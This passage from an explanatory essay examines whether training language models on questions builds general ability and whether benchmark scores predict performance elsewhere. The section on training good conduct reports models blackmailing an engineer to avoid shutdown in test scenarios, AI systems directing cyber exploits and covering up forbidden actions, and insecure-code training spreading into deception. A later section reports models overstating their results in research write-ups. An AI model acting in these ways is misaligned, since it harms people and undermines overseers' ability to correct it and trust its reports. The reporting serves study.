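| Puzzles | 40 → 58 | 11 → 29 | 20 → 33 | 2 → 29 |

Training on any of the four subjects greatly improved the mathematics score. But only practice on logic problems made the model good at logic, and only practice on puzzles helped much with puzzles.

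The gains in mathematics and science should be discounted somewhat. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would get 25%. The model started at about 10% and was still below 25% after mathematics training, so it was probably learning to give an answer that the grading program could read. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the same base model scored 43.4 on GPQA and 71.6 on MATH500, so its low starting scores here reflect the test conditions more than its knowledge.

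Training in one subject can also undo training in another. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and then on science, it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. A model trained only on science scored 38% in science, so the later mathematics training had undone much of the gain from the science training.

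Yang and colleagues suspect that mathematics benefited so widely because the base model's pretraining text contained a lot of it but few logic problems and puzzles of these kinds. They did not examine that text, so this is a guess.

### New ability or old ability brought out

If their guess is right, reinforcement learning may mostly be bringing out abilities the model already has. Researchers can check this by giving the base model more attempts and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A trained model that solves the same problem 60% of the time is far more useful, but the base model could already solve it.

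According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models did better than base models when each had a few attempts, but the base models often caught up when both had many.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct check on a small mathematics model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong with its most probable answer. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each, and its average success rate on a single try was 23.5%. Some of these successes may have been lucky, because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. The paper concludes that short training mostly teaches a model to lay out its answers in a way that uses ability it already has, while longer training can also modestly improve its reasoning.

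It can take very little to bring out this ability. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that a base model can do nearly as well as its reinforcement-learning counterpart if researchers choose the first two tokens of its answer. Two tokens are too few to teach the model mathematics, so they presumably steer it toward the kind of text in which people work through problems carefully. The training that Yin and colleagues used may also have brought out an existing ability, since about 1,000 questions produced most of the improvement in mathematics and programming.

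*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from evidence of this kind that no amount of later training can bring out a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. This is false as a general rule, since AlphaZero learned chess from random play without any pretraining. The claim is more plausible for short training runs on familiar subjects.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a better account. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities that the base model did not show even in 128 attempts, but only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The second condition is unsurprising because GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so the model learns nothing from problems so hard that every attempt fails or so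 easy that every attempt succeeds.

This also explains why researchers had reached conflicting results. Those who tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, found little new ability, while those who invented unfamiliar tasks found more.

Whether training on questions creates abilities or brings out ones the model already has matters for whether answering questions leads to general learning. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, then the breadth of these models comes from pretraining, and training on questions makes that breadth easier to use. The experiments favor this view, but they mostly involve small models and modest amounts of training. Yin and colleagues' main runs, for example, took about three hours each on eight chips. The leading companies train for far longer on many more kinds of task, so these results don't establish a limit on what reinforcement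 learning could add.

### Training in good conduct

Developers also train models to behave well, and this training too must carry over from a limited set of cases to others. Anthropic had found that models acting on their own in fictional test scenarios sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three such tests.

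Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

They then tried ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant doesn't have to resist anything. About 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like cases.

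The advice-trained model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on cases similar to the test had improved the test score but had not reduced misbehavior on other audits. Anthropic had used such cases to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never used blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

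Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct actions. Their best evidence comes from leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. The model then misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than before training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the quality of the answers rather than the subject of the conversations.

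The two settings were more similar than they may sound. The users asking for advice could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. In the tests, the model faced much the same temptation itself and had to act rather than only talk.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning and the improvement still spread, which also complicates the contrast that Huan and colleagues drew. This may be because Claude Sonnet 4 trained on advice it had written itself, whereas Huan and colleagues' model imitated a different model. How far the training text departs from what a model would naturally write may matter more than the training method.

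Bad behavior can also spread from one field to others. Researchers have found that models trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice and deceiving people in conversations unrelated to code.

Good conduct does not transfer reliably. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the most obvious training failed to carry over, and they had to try many variants before finding one that did. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents don't show which part of the training failed, but Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, thinks developers increasingly need to study a model's internals to anticipate how training will affect its conduct.

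### Why narrow training spreads in a pretrained model

Training Watson on questions in one field could do little to improve it in others, because training mostly adjusted the weights of scorers that engineers had written. A better weight for the scorer that checked dates helped with clues about dates, but Watson couldn't use it to write a program or plan a task. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, so training on shogi couldn't improve its chess.

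A language model uses the same adjustable numbers for every task. Pretraining has already shaped them to predict proofs, code, legal arguments and advice columns, many of which involve working in steps, checking results and fixing mistakes. If training on mathematics makes the model do these things more often, it will probably do them more often in other fields too. Instruction tuning depends on similar sharing, which is why FLAN could follow instructions for types of task left out of its training.

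The same account explains the failures. A model that learns a habit of writing "Wait" will do so in emails as well as proofs. Training on mathematics improved performance on logic problems only a little, presumably because pretraining had produced little skill at them for the training to bring out. And MQAN, which had learned little beyond word meanings before it was trained on its ten tasks, did worse at translation when it had to use the same parameters for the other nine.

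There is some direct evidence that how a model generalizes from fine-tuning depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents describing how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents, so the fine-tuning examples alone did not determine what the models learned from them.

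Nobody has yet traced the whole mechanism inside a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified a small set of internal features that mattered for arithmetic, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy. But strengthening those features in the base model produced only a small fraction of the improvement from reinforcement learning, so the training must have changed more than those features.

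If this account is right, training on questions can improve a wide range of abilities only in a system that already has them in some form.

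## Whether high scores on question tests predict ability elsewhere

A test score can predict abilities that practicing for the test doesn't improve. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on spatial puzzles, although learning words doesn't teach them to rotate shapes. Similarly, a language model's score on exam questions could be a good guide to how well it writes programs, even if practice on exam questions didn't improve its programming.

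General models that beat others on question tests usually beat them at many other tasks too. But a high score is much less useful for predicting whether a model can do an unusual task or will get an easy one right every time.

### How one factor can account for many scores

Researchers who compare many models on many tests start with correlations. The correlation between two tests is 1 if the models' scores on one rise exactly in step with their scores on the other, and 0 if the scores are unrelated.

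Suppose researchers test a large group of models on history, algebra and programming, and the scores on each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.7. The researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance, a measure of spread, of 1, which makes the total variance 3. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of this total as possible. Here every test gets the same weight, and the sum accounts for 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4 of the 3 units, or 80%. If the correlations were all 0, the best sum could account for only 1 unit, or 33%.

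Statisticians call this principal component analysis. A related method, factor analysis, is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so results from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

When one factor accounts for 80% of the variation, someone who knows a model's overall score can estimate its score on each test fairly well. The scores themselves may still be low, since a group of models that all did badly on every test, some slightly less badly than others, could produce the same figure. A task that every model fails doesn't affect the figure, because the models' scores on it don't differ.

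### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks. Many of the models were versions of GPT-3 or its contemporaries. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but Burnell and colleagues needed three factors rather than one to describe the scores. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and the basic ability to model language.

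Across 29 models, scores on Natural Questions, Google's set of questions about Wikipedia passages, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on summarizing news articles but only 0.67 with scores on solving school mathematics problems. A good score on Natural Questions was therefore a better guide to other work with texts than to mathematics, though the figures are rough because there were so few models.

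Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public collection and had 591 after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking intelligence tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

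The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the tests for models were less varied. Nine of the 12 drew their questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have made the factor look stronger.

Later studies also found one dominant factor. They include *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026); and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026).

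| Study | Models | Tests | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by one factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half, by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Zhu | 96, counting some models at several settings | 12 | 79%, by one factor |

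Burnell and colleagues may have found more factors than the later studies partly because they included tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Models with instruction tuning tended to be worse at this but better at reasoning, so scores on the two did not rise together. The later studies mostly used tests on which developers want their models to do well.

Epoch AI's lower figure may be the best guide to varied work, because its tests included playing games, operating a computer and interpreting video. Epoch AI also found a weaker second factor. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming and computer tasks.

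### Shared data, size and age

Newer and larger language models tend to be better at everything, so if a study mixes old models with new ones, almost any two tests will rank them similarly, whatever the tests measure. In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children between 5 and 15, but only because both increase with age. Epoch AI itself warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will have higher correlations for this reason.

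Researchers can check how much this matters by first estimating what score a model of a given age or size would usually get. They then compare only how far each model falls above or below that estimate. Three studies did this, and in all of them the agreement between tests shrank but did not disappear:

- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 19 models on five tests. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation, and still for 77% after Krakauer allowed for release dates.
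- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for size.
- Zhu allowed for release dates, and the main factor's share of what the tests had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true drop could be zero or about twice as large.

These adjustments may overcorrect, because newer models really are better. If developers have improved models' skills in both mathematics and programming over time, removing the effect of time hides a real connection between the two skills.

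*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that pretraining on internet text, which nearly all language models share, largely determines their performance on very different tests. Researchers can't control for this shared training as they can for age, because no comparable group of models has learned in some other way.

This is a serious problem for claims that models have something like human general intelligence, because the factor could reflect the models' training text. It matters less for prediction. If the same training text makes a model good at both history and programming, a history score will help predict a programming score. But it won't predict performance on tasks that the shared training doesn't help with.

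Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. A high exam score would predict success at an unfamiliar task in the deep world, but in the contingent world only if developers had also worked on that task.

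The second factor is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models equally good at advanced mathematics. In the training experiments with small models, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved programming a lot but logic puzzles only a little, which fits a mixture of the two worlds.

#### Predicting a test from the others

The most direct check is to hide one test and try to predict its scores from the rest. Zhu did this for four tests meant to resemble paid work or multi-step computer tasks, including GDPval, in which models produce the kinds of work that professionals do. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Release date and model scale alone accounted for only 46%, so the other scores contained a lot of information beyond how new or large a model was.

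This is good evidence that a strong general score predicts practical ability. But when Zhu hid one of the four work-related tests, the prediction still used scores from the other three, so we don't know how well exam questions alone would have predicted the hidden score. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

The common factor's share was only 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, and Krakauer suggested that the factor was weakening as developers began to specialize. But the 64% figure came from four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still had one dominant factor.

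### Humanity's Last Exam

One way to find out what a particular score means in practice is to follow a single test as scores rise and see what else the models learn to do. Comparisons between models cannot show this.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, when leading models had nearly mastered many older exams. It has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that the best model got 8% right. The score was low partly because they had rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

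Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but that it would not, by itself, suggest that a model could do research on its own or had artificial general intelligence.

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had passed 40% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 could use tools, unlike the models of early 2025, so tools may account for some of the rise.

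A score of 74% is also closer to the maximum than it looks, because some of the exam's official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers in chemistry and biology were likely wrong. If 16% of all the answers were wrong, a model that got every question right would score 84%. A higher score would require repeating some of the official mistakes, which would suggest that the model had seen the answers.

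#### Proofs of open problems

As exam scores rose, AI systems also began to do important research in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

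These proofs are much better evidence of research ability than any exam score, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to memorize. Anyone who expected models to become useful in mathematical research as their exam scores rose was right. That is consistent with Phan and colleagues' claim, which was only that a high score would not be enough to show such an ability.

The proofs also took a very different kind of effort from an exam question. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The proofs show what AI can achieve at its best, sometimes with expert help. Because each proof needed only one successful attempt, they are a poor guide to how often a single model would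 succeed at a typical research problem.

#### A test of AI research

For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a method for training AI that would work as well as a recent human-invented method they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

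Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task either. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show whether they would have invented it.

Feedback may partly explain the difference from mathematics, where a computer can check proofs with little computation. To judge a new training method, a system has to spend computing time on experiments, choose them well and interpret noisy results, and closed exam questions test little of this.

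Epoch AI tested only two models on one task, and stronger models have since replaced them, so its result doesn't set a limit on what AI can do in research. But it clearly shows that models can be very good at answering questions and still do badly at related work.

### Easy questions

We usually assume that a person who passes a very hard exam can also do easy things, but this assumption is less safe with models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that are simple for people. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

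The prompts come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group require the same skill but differ in their details. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 18 models six tries at every prompt. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four prompts in a group, which takes 16 correct answers. This standard is demanding. If a model gets one prompt right on five of its six tries, only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the mistake, so the model scores one in three on that prompt alone. The five best models averaged 86% by this standard, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

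Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 tries right on only about 70% of prompts (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It scored higher because its mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Users can find and work around a weakness like this more easily than random slips.

The test makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on a test panel had gotten wrong. Four people who tried one prompt from each group got 91% right, which the best models beat on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not measure people's consistency, but someone who slipped at random 9% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about one time in five.

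#### Where the errors are

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Models often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects, especially overlapping ones. Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images, because it does little to help a model that has misread an image. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 98% for consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks at high reasoning effort and 55% at low effort. On vision tasks, it scored 70% at high effort and 67% at low effort.

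People and models also did poorly on different tasks. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A model that does well on questions people find hard therefore may not do well on questions people find easy.

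Epoch AI had suggested checking whether models' general ability extends to an unusual test they could not have seen. Humanity's First Exam comes fairly close to such a test, since Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of its prompts private. The companies' small, fast models did worst, as expected from their general scores. But Claude Fable 5.2, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked first overall that month, came ninth for consistency.

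The way Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts may have contributed to that low ranking. Their panel eventually had three Gemini models, three Claude models and only one from OpenAI. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the selection would have favored OpenAI, whose models took three of the top four places.

### Leaked questions

A test's scores predict ability elsewhere less well when its questions have leaked into the text that models train on. Suppose a model can solve half the questions of a certain kind and has memorized the answers to 40 of the 100 questions on a test. It gets those 40 right, plus half of the other 60, for a score of 70. A better model that can solve 60% of such questions but has memorized none of the answers scores 60. The test ranks the two models in the wrong order, and the first would score only about 50 on a test of new questions.

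Leaks can also make the common factor look stronger. If one developer's training text includes the questions from many tests, its models will do well on all of them. The scores would then correlate across tests, and a researcher might mistake that correlation for evidence of general ability.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say there is evidence of leaks across widely used sets of tests. They add that models often reach the top of a leading test within two years, after which the test can no longer distinguish between them.

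A model can also rely on memory without having seen the exact question. Kearns cites studies in which scores changed sharply after researchers reworded a question or changed the names in an arithmetic problem. An extra sentence had similarly misled the programs that read SQuAD paragraphs. In Humanity's First Exam, 8% of the wrong answers came from a model ignoring a detail that distinguished the question from a familiar one. For example, some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though a key condition had changed.

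Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that stay private, change every month or use newly generated questions each time. When researchers have used new questions, leaks have sometimes turned out to have only a small effect. The free Qwen model, for example, scored only two points lower on *Jeopardy!* clues that aired after its training ended.

### What a high score implied for Watson

After Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that the win did not necessarily make it intelligent. As Ilić and Gignac recount, he expected a system designed for the quiz to do badly on reasoning tasks, and proposed giving Watson a new set of IQ tests written by experts. In an easier version, engineers could add data and programs to suit the tests, as they had for *Jeopardy!*. In a harder version, the computer could use only the programs it already had.

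IBM's work on medical questions was a little like the easier challenge, and after much preparation Watson got about half of them right. It had no way to attempt the harder challenge. Ilić and Gignac think language models have met the harder challenge to some extent, because developers are not supposed to train them on the tests. Leaked questions are one reason for that qualification.

Watson's high score was good evidence that it would do well on more *Jeopardy!* clues. It was weaker evidence that Watson would do well on other short factual questions once engineers had spent weeks adapting it. Nobody could measure how well the score predicted skill at programming or summarizing, because Watson could do neither.

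A general model can take all these tests without being rebuilt, so researchers can measure how closely its abilities are correlated. A model that scores much higher than others on hard exam questions will probably also write better programs and make fewer mistakes in ordinary office work. But anyone who needs a model to count overlapping objects in photographs, or to invent a new training method, should test it on that job first.
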